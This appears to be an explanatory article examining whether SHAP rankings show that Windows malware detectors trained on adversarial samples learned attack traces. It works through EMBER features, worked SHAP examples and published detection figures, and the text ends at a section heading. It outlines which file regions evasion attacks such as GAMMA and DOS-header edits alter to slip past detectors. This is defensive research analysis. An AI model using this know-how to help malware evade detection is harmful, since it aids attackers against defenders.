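# Can SHAP feature rankings show that a security classifier has learned to recognise the attack instead of the threat?

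## What does it mean to read a shortcut off a feature ranking?

A security classifier, or detector, is a machine-learning model that labels a program, a network connection, a voice recording or a text prompt as harmful or harmless. Attackers alter harmful inputs until a detector labels them harmless. Developers then add altered inputs to the training data, hoping the retrained detector will catch them. To find out what the detector learned, many researchers use SHAP, which divides the credit for a prediction among the model's input features. They rank the features by credit for each kind of attack, see that the top features match what the attack changed, and conclude that the detector has learned to recognise the traces the attacks leave.

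The conclusion matters because a detector that relies on the marks of known attacks may miss the next attack, and may raise alarms over harmless files that carry the same marks by accident. But a ranking summarises numbers about one finished model, and it takes several more steps to conclude how that model came to work as it does and when it will fail. These steps are easiest to follow in Windows malware detectors, because the features have names and researchers know which part of the file each attack changes.

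### From a program file to a list of numbers

Static detectors judge a program from its file alone, without running it. Windows program files use a fixed layout called the Portable Executable (PE) format. The file starts with a header for DOS, an older Microsoft operating system, followed by a small stub program, both kept for compatibility. Modern Windows needs only two values from this DOS section, as Demetrio, Coull and colleagues explain in *Adversarial EXEmples* (2021). The PE header comes next and contains the processor type and the file's attributes. After it comes the optional header, which is required despite its name and holds sizes and pointers to important tables. These include tables of imports, the functions that the program uses from other software, and exports, the functions that it makes available to other software.

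After the headers, a section table lists each section's name, position and permissions. The sections hold the code, the data and resources such as icons. Each section has to start at a multiple of a fixed number of bytes, which leaves small unused gaps between them. Extra bytes can follow the last section, and Windows ignores them when it loads the program.

Most models need a fixed-length row of numbers, whatever the size of the file. The usual method for producing one comes from *EMBER* (Anderson and Roth, 2018), which released features for 1.1 million files and the code that extracts them. Five of its eight feature groups come from parsing the file: general information such as its size, header fields, imported functions, exported functions, and section properties. The other three treat the file as plain bytes and consist of a histogram of the 256 possible byte values, a second histogram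 that pairs byte values with local entropy (a measure of how random a stretch of bytes looks), and statistics on readable text.

There is no limit to the number of different functions that programs may import, so Anderson and Roth use a hash function to assign each function name to one of 1,024 slots and each library name to one of 256. Different names can land in the same slot, so a ranking with a function slot at the top does not identify which function made it important.

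This first version produced 2,351 numbers per file. The second added a group for data directories, which are the pointers in the optional header. *Machine Learning for Detecting Malware in PE Files* (2022) gives the second version's total as 2,381, and "EMBER features" below means this set. *EMBER2024* (Joyce, Zak and colleagues, 2025) enlarged the set to 2,568. Its additions include every entry of the DOS header, which had no features of its own in the earlier versions.

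Detectors that use these features are usually built from boosted decision trees. Each tree is a series of threshold comparisons, such as whether the file has more than ten sections and, if so, whether its entropy is above a certain level. Each path through a tree ends in a number, and the model adds up the numbers from all the trees to score the file. The training algorithm builds the trees one after another, fitting each new tree to the remaining errors. Developers then choose the score above which the detector flags a file, usually by deciding what share of harmless files they are willing to flag (the false positive rate). A single comparison on one feature is enough for such a model to contain a crude rule.

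Anderson and Roth trained 100 trees with default settings and caught more than 98.2% of malware at a false positive rate of 1%. They described their data as relatively easy because they kept only malware that more than 40 antivirus products had flagged. Joyce and colleagues report that a model of the same type, trained on files from the year before, caught 94.48% of malware from September to December 2024 at the same false positive rate. Neural networks can work on raw bytes instead of features, but Ponte, Gibert and colleagues (2026) compared 30 detectors in *EXE-Bench* and found that the feature-based ones did better on almost all measures, including how well they held up against attacks and over time.

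### What an attack changes, and what a detector can learn from it

An adversarial sample is a harmful program that someone has altered to get past a detector while keeping the program working. This limits what the attacker can change, because a careless edit can stop a program from running, whereas an image with a few altered pixels is still an image. Attacks on Windows detectors therefore mostly change parts of the file that Windows ignores or in which it tolerates changes.

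An attack family is all the samples from one generation method. This differs from a malware family, which is a group of related malware. *Updating Windows Malware Detectors* (Kozak, Demetrio and colleagues, 2024) assembles most of the published methods, and the table sorts them by the part of the file they change. The last column follows from EMBER's feature definitions.

| Part of the file | Attack families | Features that the change reaches |
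|---|---|---|
| DOS header and stub | Partial DOS, Full DOS, Extend DOS | Byte counts, slightly; the size of the headers if the area grows |
| Unused space between sections and padding at the end | FGSM | Byte histogram and byte entropy; file size |
| New sections with content from harmless programs | GAMMA | Number and size of sections, file size, byte counts, text statistics |
| Mixtures of header fields, new sections and appended content | Gym-Malware, MAB-Malware, AMG | Potentially every group |

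An attack's trace is the change in measured features that it leaves in the samples it alters. If $x(z)$ is the row of features for a program $z$ and $z'$ is the altered version, the trace is whatever recurs in the difference $x(z') - x(z)$ across the family. *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* (2019) describes the nearest notion in the literature, "side-effect features", which change only because the altered program must remain valid and working. A trace includes those changes and also the ones the attacker wanted.

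The trace an attack leaves depends on the feature set as much as on the attack. Partial DOS rewrites 58 bytes, about 0.006% of a one-million-byte file. This barely changes the byte histogram, and nothing else in the 2,381 EMBER features records those bytes directly. The 2025 feature set has entries for the DOS header, so the same attack leaves a clear trace there.

Adversarial training means training a detector on data that include adversarial samples labelled as harmful. Kozak and colleagues distinguish an incremental version, which continues training an existing detector, from a full version, which starts again with the old and new data together. In both versions, every program that the attack has altered is labelled harmful. Unless the data also include harmless programs altered in the same way, the trace that the attack leaves predicts the label, and the detector can learn to use it.

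*Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (2016) describes a related problem in an image model. After training on images altered by a simple one-step attack, the model classified altered images much more accurately than clean ones. The attack used the correct label to compute each alteration, so the alteration revealed the label. The effect disappeared with attacks that didn't use the correct label. Comparing the two accuracies was enough to expose the problem, without any explanation method.

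### From one prediction to a ranking

SHAP rests on a rule that Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1951 for dividing the proceeds of a joint effort among the people who took part. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, applied it to models: the features are the participants, and the prediction is what they share. Let $D$ be the set of all $d$ features, and let $v(S)$ be the output that one would expect from the model for a given file if one knew only the features in the set $S$. The SHAP value of feature $i$ is

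$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq D \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

The bracketed term is the change in expected output when feature $i$ joins the features already known. The fraction is the share of all possible orderings in which exactly the features in $S$ come before $i$. The sum is therefore the average change that feature $i$ makes, over every order of revealing the features one at a time.

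A detector cannot run with features missing, so SHAP fills the gaps with values from background data and averages the outputs. Interventional SHAP draws these values independently of the known features, while conditional SHAP draws values consistent with them. The choice matters for malware because the EMBER feature groups depend heavily on one another, as Mohseni, Raff and Gaur argue in *Why Is SHAP Not a Reliable Standalone Explanation Framework for Malware Detection?* (2026).

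An invented detector illustrates the formula. It has two yes-or-no features, whether a file has many sections and whether it imports a suspicious function. It scores a file 0.9 if both are true, 0.5 if the file has many sections but no suspicious import, and 0.1 otherwise, and it flags any file that scores 0.5 or more. The four combinations of feature values are equally common in the background data, so the two versions of SHAP agree.

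For a file with both features, the expected score when neither is known is the average over the four combinations, $(0.9 + 0.5 + 0.1 + 0.1)/4 = 0.4$. Knowing only that the file has many sections raises it to $(0.9 + 0.5)/2 = 0.7$, and knowing only that it has the import raises it to $(0.9 + 0.1)/2 = 0.5$. Knowing both raises it to 0.9.

Two features can be added in two orders, which SHAP weights equally. When the section count comes first, it raises the expected score from 0.4 to 0.7, a gain of 0.3. When it comes after the import, it raises the score from 0.5 to 0.9, a gain of 0.4. Its SHAP value is the average of these gains, 0.35. The import adds 0.1 when it comes first and 0.2 when it comes second, so its SHAP value is 0.15. The two values sum to 0.5, the difference between the base value of 0.4 and the actual score of 0.9.

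That last property, which Lundberg and Lee call local accuracy, holds in general. They show that Shapley's rule is the only additive way of sharing credit that has this property, gives a missing feature no credit, and does not lower a feature's credit when a change to the model leaves its contribution the same or larger. Computing the values is hard because 2,381 features have $2^{2381}$ subsets. *Explainable AI for Trees* (Lundberg, Erion and colleagues, 2019) presents an algorithm that computes exact values for tree-based models in reasonable time, which is one reason SHAP is so often used with boosted-tree detectors.

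The same arithmetic gives values for all four kinds of file:

| Many sections | Suspicious import | Score | SHAP value of sections | SHAP value of import |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | 0.9 | +0.35 | +0.15 |
| yes | no | 0.5 | +0.25 | −0.15 |
| no | yes | 0.1 | −0.35 | +0.05 |
| no | no | 0.1 | −0.25 | −0.05 |

In the third row, the file has few sections, so the import makes no difference to the score, which is 0.1 with or without it. The import's SHAP value is still +0.05, because in one of the two orderings the import comes first, when the file might still have had many sections. A SHAP value is an average over hypothetical states of knowledge, and it need not equal the effect of changing that feature in that file.

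To turn the values for single files into a feature ranking, researchers average each column over a set of files and sort the features by the result. Most rankings average the absolute values, because signed values can cancel. Over the four rows above, the signed values of each feature average to zero, although the detector uses both features. The averages of the absolute values are 0.30 for the section count and 0.10 for the import, which is a sensible order.

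Ranking features by absolute SHAP value discards the direction of their effect. Suppose an attack appends harmless-looking text to malware, and the text statistics then lower the detector's maliciousness score. Those statistics may rank at the top for this attack family, and they match what the attack changed, but they rank there because the attack is working. A feature can count as a sign by which the detector recognises the attack only if its SHAP values point towards "harmful", which an absolute ranking doesn't show.

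Averaging also combines the size of an effect with its frequency, as Lundberg and colleagues point out. A feature with a SHAP value of 0.30 in one file out of ten and zero in the rest averages 0.03, the same as a feature with a value of 0.03 in every file. If an attack family makes up a tenth of a test set, the features that matter only for that family can rank too low to notice, which is a good reason to compute a separate ranking for each family. Lundberg and colleagues prefer a plot with one dot per file, which shows size, frequency and direction separately.

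### Four claims

The word "shortcut" has a fairly settled meaning in machine learning. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard tests and fail under more demanding conditions. In its toy example, a network learns to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars are always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network does well on new pictures with the same arrangement, but its accuracy falls to chance when the shapes can appear anywhere, because it had learned position instead of shape. No test with the original arrangement could have revealed this. Likewise, a detector with a high detection rate on adversarial samples from the same generators that supplied its training data could have learned either a sound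 rule or a shortcut.

*Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) distinguishes spurious correlations, which are links in the data between the label and something irrelevant to the task, from shortcuts, which exist only when a model bases its decisions on such a link. What counts as irrelevant depends on the task, and in security it is often unclear. *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (2020) warns that the same correlation may be a valid signal in one setting and an artificial shortcut in another, and recommends explanation methods to expose what a model has learned. Attack traces are one of the unclear cases. Few honest developers fill the gaps in their programs with specially computed bytes, so such bytes are probably fair evidence of bad intent, while a high section count is much weaker evidence.

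An attack-specific shortcut is a learned rule that flags an input because it carries one attack's trace, whether or not the input is harmful. The invented detector has roughly this kind of rule if the attack adds sections. A harmless program with many sections and no suspicious import scores 0.5, and the detector flags it.

When a researcher reads such a shortcut off a SHAP ranking, four different claims are in play:

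1. The altered files carry a trace.
2. The detector's output depends on that trace.
3. The detector acquired this dependence by training on the attack.
4. Detection of the altered files rests on the trace and would fail without it.

Claim 1 concerns only the files. It predicts that altering programs consistently changes the same features in the same direction, and that a simple classifier could use those features to separate altered malware from unmodified malware. Testing this requires neither the detector nor SHAP. Claim 1 can be true even if the other claims are false, because a detector may not use a measurable trace of the alteration.

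Claim 2 is about how the detector maps features to scores. If it is true, changing a file's trace features while holding everything else fixed will change the score. For the detector to recognise the attack by its trace, adding the trace must raise the score. SHAP values are more relevant to this claim than to the other three, although the +0.05 in the table shows that the credit SHAP gives a feature can differ from that feature's effect on the score.

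Claim 3 adds that the detector learned the dependence from the attack samples in its training data. If so, the dependence should shrink or disappear when the same model is trained on the same data without the attack family. A ranking from one detector cannot show whether it does. The comparison matters for Windows malware because ordinary programs share features with attack traces. Anderson and Roth note that packers, which compress a program and unpack it when it runs, create their own sections. A detector that was never trained on adversarial samples may have learned from packed malware to treat unusual sections as suspicious. Its SHAP ranking for samples with added sections could then look just like that of a detector that learned the rule from the attack.

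Claim 4, the strongest, is that a detector which flags an adversarial sample will stop flagging it once the trace is gone. Dependence in the sense of claim 2 does not imply this, as a second invented detector shows. It uses the same two features, background data and threshold as the first, but scores 1.0 when both features are present, 0.8 for many sections alone, 0.6 for the suspicious import alone and 0 for neither. For a file with both, the SHAP values are 0.25 for the section count and 0.15 for the import, so the section count ranks first, as it did with the first detector. If the extra sections are removed, the first detector's score drops from 0.9 to 0.1 and it misses the file. The second detector's score drops from 1.0 to 0.6, which is still above the threshold, so it still flags the file. SHAP ranks the features in the same order for both detectors, but claim 4 is true only of the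 first.

An informative test of claim 4 on real malware removes the features that mark the file as altered but keeps those that make it look harmless. The two need separating because a trace usually has two effects at once. Content copied from harmless programs may lower the score, while the extra sections that hold it may raise the score of a detector trained on the attack. Undoing every change restores the original malware, which the detector probably flags on its ordinary features. That result would not be evidence against claim 4, because the features that made the file look harmless were removed too.

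## What did SHAP show about a detector trained on adversarial programs?

EXE-scanner, a Windows malware detector, is a real example for the four claims. Kozak and colleagues built it as an add-on to detectors already in use. The existing, or base, detector checks every file first, and EXE-scanner then checks only the files that the base detector passed. The combined system flags a file if either model does, so the add-on can catch more malware and raise more false alarms, but it can't undo the base detector's correct detections.

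The study has two versions, from May 2024 and May 2025, and only the later one contains a SHAP analysis. Their training sets are the same size, but they use different harmless test files and detection thresholds, so their figures for recall (the share of harmful files that a detector flags) are not interchangeable. The earlier version gives counts that make some of the later version's percentages easier to interpret.

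### Altered and harmful were the same thing in training

EXE-scanner is a boosted-tree model that uses the 2,381 EMBER features. Kozak and colleagues trained it on 100,000 goodware files and 119,411 adversarial samples. They left out unmodified malware because they expected the base detector to catch it and wanted a small model focused on the attacks.

That is a sensible way to build an add-on, but it makes it hard to find out what the add-on learned. Files can be harmless or harmful, and altered or unaltered, but the training set had files from only two of these four groups.

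| | Harmless | Harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 100,000 | 0 |
| Altered by an attack | 0 | 119,411 |

All the harmful files had been altered and none of the harmless ones had, so a model could match the labels by recognising either alteration or malware. Ordinary adversarial training has a milder form of this problem because it includes unmodified malware, so the model has to flag some harmful files that show no trace of an attack.

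The two classes also came from different places. All the training malware came from VirusShare, a public malware repository, which Kozak and colleagues list as a limitation. The goodware in the first version consisted of 1,592 programs from a fresh Windows 10 installation, 5,000 from public GitHub repositories, and 100,000 ready-made feature rows from the EMBER test set. The validation and test sets together held 6,558 goodware files, just under the 6,592 from Windows and GitHub combined, so the 100,000 goodware training files must be the EMBER rows. A model could therefore separate the training classes by differences between the two collections, such as when their programs were typically built.

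The dataset also contains, on average, more than six altered versions of each original program. Kozak and colleagues started with 20,000 malware files and discarded some, and the training, validation and test sets contain 133,896 adversarial samples in all. The parts of a program that the attacks leave untouched recur in its altered versions, across several attack families. The test samples came from programs that were not in the training set, so memorising individual programs would not have helped EXE-scanner in the tests, but learning what VirusShare programs have in common would have helped.

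The model was large enough to learn rules for recognising attacks, malware in general and the VirusShare collection all at once. Its 1,000 trees can have up to 2,048 leaves each, or about two million in total, and it was trained on 219,411 files.

### What the SHAP analysis reported

Kozak and colleagues computed SHAP values for each attack family and looked for features that stood out in one family but not in the others. They found no such feature for Partial DOS or Full DOS, the two attacks that rewrite existing bytes at the start of the file. They found distinctive features for the other families, which they matched to what the attacks change only after seeing the results. They concluded that EXE-scanner had learned to recognise the marks that particular attacks leave.

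Such matches are plausible. Extend DOS enlarges the headers, and one EMBER feature is their size. GAMMA adds sections, and Lobascio, Andresini and colleagues, in *Adversarial Training to Improve Accuracy and Robustness*, count 255 EMBER features that describe sections. A tree model trained on thousands of samples from each family would very likely use some measurements like these.

The lack of a distinctive feature for the two families is just as plausible, because the EMBER features barely capture changes to the DOS header. If SHAP had ranked a DOS-header feature highly anyway, its ranking would have been suspect.

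Kozak and colleagues omitted some features that mattered for every family, including the timestamp, from the published list because they belonged to the original malware and not to the attacks. That's reasonable if the aim is to describe how the families differ. But a high SHAP value for the timestamp is evidence, as far as SHAP values are evidence, that the add-on's output depends on something that was in the file before anyone altered it. This would not be unusual for a malware detector. *Empirical Quantification of Spurious Correlations in Malware Detection* (2025) reports agreement among earlier studies that neural-network detectors of Windows malware rely too heavily on metadata, the descriptive fields of a file.

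Once the shared features are removed, the top features left on each family's list will tend to be specific to that family, even if they have little effect on the detector's output. Suppose, as an invented example, that the timestamp has an average absolute SHAP value of 0.40 in every family, and that the section count has a value of 0.05 for GAMMA and 0.01 elsewhere. Without the timestamp, the section count can be listed as GAMMA's distinctive feature. The same would be true if the timestamp's value were 0.05 and the section count's value for GAMMA were 0.40. The first detector mostly recognises the original malware and the second mostly recognises the attack, but their lists of distinctive features look the same.

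SHAP results also depend on the background data. Mohseni and colleagues argue that a SHAP result means little unless the background and the rule for missing features are stated, and the EXE-scanner study states neither. If the background is goodware, SHAP divides up the difference between an altered malware file and typical goodware, which includes everything that makes the file malware. Isolating the attack requires a background of unmodified malware, because the traits that altered and unmodified malware share then largely cancel out, and SHAP attributes more of the difference to what the attack changed. *Evaluating Realistic Adversarial Attacks against Machine Learning Models* (2024) compared altered files with their originals and interpreted the differences as shifts in feature importance. It did not conclude that the detector had a separate rule for each attack.

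### The add-on also caught malware that nobody had altered

The SHAP reading can be checked against the study's detection figures. With the threshold set for a 1% false positive rate, the base detector caught 91.18% of the adversarial samples, and adding EXE-scanner raised this to 97.27%. For unmodified malware, recall rose from 90.88% to 92.69%.

The add-on only receives files that the base detector passed, so the share of missed malware it catches is more informative than its total recall. The base detector missed 8.82% of the adversarial samples, and the add-on caught about 69% of those misses (6.09 percentage points). It caught only about 20% of the unmodified malware that the base detector missed (1.81 of 9.12 points).

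The files in the 20% carry no trace of an attack, because nobody had altered them. If EXE-scanner responded only to such traces, it should flag unmodified malware about as rarely as it flags goodware. In the first version of the study, Kozak and colleagues paired EXE-scanner with ten commercial antivirus products. It wrongly flagged 11 or 12 of 5,983 goodware files that each product had passed, about 0.2%. The recall figures for the same test imply that it caught between 16% and 63% of the unmodified malware that each product had missed. EXE-scanner therefore responds to something in malware that no attack put there.

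It is unclear what that something is. It could be real signs of harmful behaviour, such as suspicious imports, or features that ordinary malware happens to share with attack traces, such as the unusual sections that packers create. It could also be peculiarities of the VirusShare collection, since the unmodified test malware came from there too. In each case, the add-on could flag a file without an attack having taken place.

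The 69% is far higher than the 20%, and the obvious explanation is that alteration itself raises the add-on's score, as claim 2 requires. How strongly the gap supports claim 2 depends on which programs the base detector missed.

If the missed adversarial samples mostly came from programs that the base detector also missed in their original form, the add-on would be flagging most of the altered versions of those programs and passing most of the originals. The alteration would have to account for the gap, because nothing else differs between the versions. The base detector probably did miss some programs in both forms, since most of the attacks were aimed at other models and its recall was nearly the same on altered malware (91.18%) as on unmodified malware (90.88%).

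If there was instead little overlap, the missed adversarial samples would be typical malware that an attack had hidden from the base detector, while the missed unmodified files would be odd programs that are hard for any detector to classify. An add-on that didn't use traces could still do much better on the typical malware. The study reports totals for each group and does not pair altered files with their originals, so we can't tell how much of the gap comes from the alterations. The two figures together make claim 2 likely for some of the detections, but they don't quantify claim 4, because nobody removed the traces from the files that the add-on caught.

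### Families with and without a distinctive feature

In the revised study, EXE-scanner helped more against the two header attacks for which SHAP identified no distinctive feature than against Extend DOS and FGSM, which each had one. Adding it cut the share of samples that escaped detection by 64% and 62% for the two header attacks, but by only 34% for Extend DOS and 9% for FGSM. If EXE-scanner caught altered files by their distinctive features, it should have done worst on the attacks without one.

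The comparison is weaker than it looks, because the base detector misses few files in some of these families. The first version of the study gives the counts. The table groups attacks that Kozak and colleagues ran in two settings. The row for unmodified malware is an approximation based on their totals.

| Files | Missed by the base detector | Still missed with EXE-scanner | Share of misses recovered |
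|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified malware | about 125 | about 65 | about 48% |
| Partial DOS | 26 | 8 | 69% |
| Full DOS | 19 | 8 | 58% |
| Extend DOS | 78 | 21 | 73% |
| FGSM | 7 | 4 | 43% |
| GAMMA | 77 | 8 | 90% |
| Gym-Malware | 38 | 5 | 87% |
| AMG | 104 | 4 | 96% |
| MAB-Malware | 336 | 17 | 95% |

The FGSM figure depends on seven files. Extend DOS did worse than the two header attacks in the revised study but slightly better than both in the first version, so their order is weak evidence. The difference in threshold may partly explain the change. The first version's validation set had 575 goodware files, so a 1% false positive rate meant five or six files, and a few unusual harmless programs could move the threshold noticeably.

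A broader pattern in the table is probably more reliable. The add-on recovered about half of the missed unmodified malware, 64% of the missed samples from the two header attacks combined, and 94% of those from GAMMA, Gym-Malware, AMG and MAB-Malware. For these last four families, average changes ranged from about 130,000 to 2.7 million bytes edited or added, compared with about a hundred for the header attacks. So recovery was highest where the trace was largest, as claim 2 predicts. The overlap problem applies here too, though, because large alterations are also better at hiding typical malware from the base detector.

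The header attacks largely avoid that problem. Partial DOS barely changes a file's EMBER features, so the model receives nearly the same input as it would for the original. In the first version, the add-on recovered these files at a rate not far above its rate for unmodified malware, given that only 45 files are involved. The simplest explanation is that it recognised the original programs. The revised study fits that explanation less well, since the recovery rates were 64% and 62% for the header attacks and only 20% for unmodified malware. Small changes in byte counts may matter more than the SHAP list suggests, or the few missed files in these families may be atypical.

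Another test in the first version used MalConv, a neural network that takes raw bytes as input and that the header attacks were designed to evade. MalConv alone caught 66.53% of the Partial DOS samples and 45.56% of the Full DOS samples. Adding EXE-scanner behind it raised recall to 93.47% and 94.00%. These were the lowest figures for any attack family with the add-on, and recall for Full DOS was also among the lowest in the revised study, so the lack of a visible trace may well make these attacks harder to detect. But the add-on still recovered 80% and 89% of the files that MalConv had missed, without any distinctive feature to rely on. The attacks had changed bytes that MalConv uses but that EMBER features barely measure. Undoing the changes would have left EXE-scanner's input almost unchanged, so claim 4 is probably false for most of these files.

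A detector can catch an altered file by recognising either the original malware or the trace left by the attack. In *Demystifying the Role of Rule-based Detection in AI Systems*, Ponte, Demetrio and colleagues (2025) placed about 2,700 hand-written byte patterns before a learned detector and tested the combination with GAMMA. Any pattern that matched the original malware also matched the altered version, because GAMMA adds content without removing any. When GAMMA added content from one particular harmless program, that content always matched a rule, so adding more sections made the malware easier to catch. With written rules, a researcher can look up which pattern matched and whether it lies in the old or the new part of the file. In a model with a thousand trees, the original malware and the trace can both contribute to one score, and removing the shared features from the ranking hides the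 original malware's contribution.

A shortcut might also cause false alarms on harmless programs. In the first version, Kozak and colleagues compared the add-on with two kinds of adversarial training. Retraining the base detector from scratch with adversarial samples raised its false positive rate from 1.05% to 1.77%, and it flagged 73 goodware files that it had previously passed. The researchers suggest that some adversarial samples resemble goodware, because the attacks change only a few header bytes or add content from harmless programs, and that the retrained model confuses the two.

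That may be right, but the numbers could also reflect the ordinary effects of retraining. A rise of 0.72 points on 5,983 files is about 43 files, so the retrained model must also have corrected about 30 old false alarms. Retraining often changes how a model classifies borderline files, and the study has no model retrained without adversarial samples for comparison. EXE-scanner itself added only three false alarms to those of the base detector. This is evidence against a crude rule that flags every trace, but only if some of the harmless test files carried traces like the ones in training. Programs from Windows and GitHub may contain very few such traces.

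### The gain almost vanished on newer files

Kozak and colleagues also tested EXE-scanner on files from 2022 to 2024, using the same attack generators. Adding it to the base detector raised recall on adversarial samples from 69.58% to 69.70%. It recovered about 0.4% of the samples the base detector missed, compared with about 69% in the main test.

This result is the hardest to reconcile with the idea that EXE-scanner recognises attacks by their traces. The generators changed the same parts of the files as before, and the base detector missed many more altered files, so the add-on had far more to find. Yet it found almost nothing, and there are at least three possible reasons.

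The add-on may have relied on traits of the original malware, or of the collection it came from. The newer programs would then lack those traits, and the attack's traces alone would not have been enough to detect the programs. This explanation fits the other evidence well, since the timestamp mattered for every attack family, all the training malware came from one repository, and the add-on also caught some unaltered malware.

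Ordinary file statistics may have shifted instead. An attack changes a file's features relative to where they started, but a decision tree compares them with fixed values. Adding 2,048 bytes to a file of 100,000 bytes increases its size by about 2%. In a file of ten million bytes, the increase is about 0.02%, which may be too small to move byte frequencies across a threshold. EXE-scanner could then have learned the trace and still fail to recognise it in larger files. This is a good explanation for attacks that add little. It's less convincing for GAMMA, which added ten sections to each file in the first version of the study, a large change for almost any program.

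The third possible explanation is the fixed threshold. The altered files might still score higher than goodware but fall below a threshold chosen for older data. Detectors of this type do get worse over time at a fixed threshold. In *EXE-Bench*, Ponte and colleagues trained a boosted-tree model on EMBER features from 2017 and earlier. Its F1 score (a measure that combines recall with the share of alarms that are correct) was 0.99 on test files from the same period and averaged 0.78 on files from 2019 to 2022. That decline alone doesn't show whether a new threshold would have helped. For EXE-scanner, a researcher could choose a new threshold on recent goodware and measure recall again. If recall on adversarial samples recovered, the add-on would still be distinguishing altered malware from goodware, but the test wouldn't show whether it used the traces to do so.

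All three explanations could be partly true, and the published figures are not enough to tell them apart. Reliance on the original malware or its source seems the most likely main cause, because it also explains the results on unmodified malware and on the header attacks. Whatever the cause, the result rules out the simplest reading of the SHAP rankings, that an attack's trace is enough to make the add-on flag a file.

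It does not refute claim 4, that detection would fail without the trace, because a trace can be necessary without being sufficient. Suppose one path through a tree leads to a high score only if a file has both many sections and a timestamp typical of the VirusShare malware. The path would miss older malware that lacks the extra sections, as claim 4 predicts, but also newer malware that has them. Boosted trees learn such combinations easily, and a SHAP ranking that omits the timestamp would show only one of the two conditions.

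In the first version of the study, Kozak and colleagues also used 500 malware files to test attacks aimed at EXE-scanner combined with the detector in front of it. The table compares the combination's recall in this test with its recall on samples made with the same attack families but without taking EXE-scanner into account. The figures for those samples come from the full test set, so the differences are approximate.

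| Attack family | Recall when the attack ignored the add-on | Recall when the attack targeted it |
|---|---|---|
| GAMMA | 99.84% | 95.56% |
| AMG, trained version | 98.63% | 90.8% |
| AMG, random version | 98.37% | 88.2% |
| MAB-Malware, aimed at the EMBER model | 97.04% | 74.4% |
| MAB-Malware, aimed at MalConv | 99.04% | 63.0% |

The add-on was still useful, since the detectors in front caught between 6% and 54% of the samples in the targeted test without it. But recall for MAB-Malware fell by 23 and 36 points, although the attack could make the same kinds of changes as before. The attack could often avoid whatever EXE-scanner had learned about that family. The samples that got through may have carried a weaker trace or hidden more of the original malware's features, and recall doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

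## Does a different ranking for each attack mean a different rule for each attack?

Kozak and colleagues found different top features for most attack families and concluded that EXE-scanner had learned to recognise the attacks by these features. But a feature ranking depends on the files as well as the detector, so the same detector can produce different rankings for different files. The arithmetic is easiest to follow in a linear model.

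### One model, two rankings

Suppose a detector multiplies each feature by a fixed weight and adds up the results:

$$f(x) = b + \sum_i w_i x_i$$

Suppose also that the features are independent of one another, and let $\mu_i$ be the average of feature $i$ in the background data. If one knows only the features in the set $S$, the expected score uses the file's own values for those features and the averages for the rest:

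$$v(S) = b + \sum_{j \in S} w_j x_j + \sum_{j \notin S} w_j \mu_j$$

Adding feature $i$ to $S$ replaces $w_i \mu_i$ with $w_i x_i$ and leaves every other term alone. The gain is the same whichever features came before, so averaging over all the orders gives the same number:

$$\phi_i = w_i (x_i - \mu_i)$$

An attack on a trained detector can change a file's distance from the average but not the weight, because the weight is part of the model.

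A hypothetical detector has a weight of 0.5 for each section and 0.1 for each megabyte of file size. The average background file has 5 sections and a size of 2 MB. One attack adds sections to a piece of malware, and another pads the same malware with extra bytes.

| File | Sections | Size | SHAP value of sections | SHAP value of size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original malware | 5 | 2 MB | 0 | 0 |
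| With added sections | 15 | 3 MB | 5.0 | 0.1 |
| With padding | 5 | 62 MB | 0 | 6.0 |

The detector has a single formula with two fixed weights, and it could have learned both weights from ordinary malware. The section count ranks first for the attack that adds sections, and file size ranks first for the attack that pads the file. Someone who saw only these rankings might wrongly conclude that the detector has a separate rule for each attack.

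The same holds for a whole attack family. In this model, a feature's average absolute SHAP value is the size of its weight times the files' average distance from the background on that feature. If an attack changes a feature by $\Delta_i$, its SHAP value changes by $w_i \Delta_i$. A family's ranking therefore shifts towards the features the attack changed, as long as the model gives them some weight.

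A feature with zero weight never gets credit in this model, so a shift in the ranking is evidence that the altered files carry a trace (claim 1) and that the detector's output depends on it (claim 2). The shift is not evidence that the detector learned this dependence by training on the attack (claim 3), because the formula is the same wherever the weight came from.

Boosted trees are nonlinear, which makes their rankings harder to interpret. Adding ten sections to a file may cross several thresholds in the trees or none. Crossing one can also send the file down a branch that tests other features, so an attack can change the SHAP values of features it did not change. One could call the two branches different rules, but both were in the trees before the attack.

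### A detector that had never trained on the attacks

*Evaluating Realistic Adversarial Attacks against Machine Learning Models*, by Muhammad Imran, Annalisa Appice and Donato Malerba of the University of Bari, contains a version of this experiment with real malware. The researchers used a boosted-tree detector trained on the EMBER data and never on any of the attacks they studied. They altered malware with five attack methods, all aimed at the neural network MalConv. For each method, they compared the detector's top 20 features on the original files with its top 20 on the altered ones.

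The table shows how much the rankings changed. *AI-based Methods for Generating Adversarial and Synthetic Data in Cybersecurity* (Imran, 2025), a doctoral thesis on the same experiments, gives the number of files for GAMMA.

| Attack family | Part of the file it changes | Files explained | Changes in the top 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full DOS | Existing bytes in the DOS header | 6,115 | None |
| FGSM | Unused space between sections, padding at the end | 4,384 | Few |
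| Shift | New space before the first section | 3,423 | Many |
| Extend DOS | Enlarged DOS header | 7,951 | Many |
| GAMMA | New sections with content from harmless programs | 6,857 | Many |

The detector stayed the same throughout, and each altered file had its own original for comparison. If the background data also stayed the same, only the files can have caused the changes in the rankings.

The result for Full DOS was almost guaranteed, because the attack barely changes a file's EMBER features. Those small changes still mattered for a few files, and the detector caught 10 more files in altered form than in their original form. Averaging over 6,115 files hides this effect, so an unchanged ranking doesn't prove that an attack had no effect on the detector.

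The Bari researchers also measured how much each attack changed the files. GAMMA generally changed them most, both in raw bytes and in EMBER features. The GAMMA samples that evaded the tree-based detector generally had larger feature changes than those it caught. The researchers concluded that the ranking changes indicate the inputs through which GAMMA fooled the detector.

That is a reasonable interpretation. The experiment also provides a baseline that was missing for EXE-scanner. Any detector that uses section counts and header sizes would probably have different top features for GAMMA and Extend DOS, even if it had trained on neither. So distinctive features for each family are weak evidence that EXE-scanner learned them from the attacks.

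### Larger shifts in network traffic

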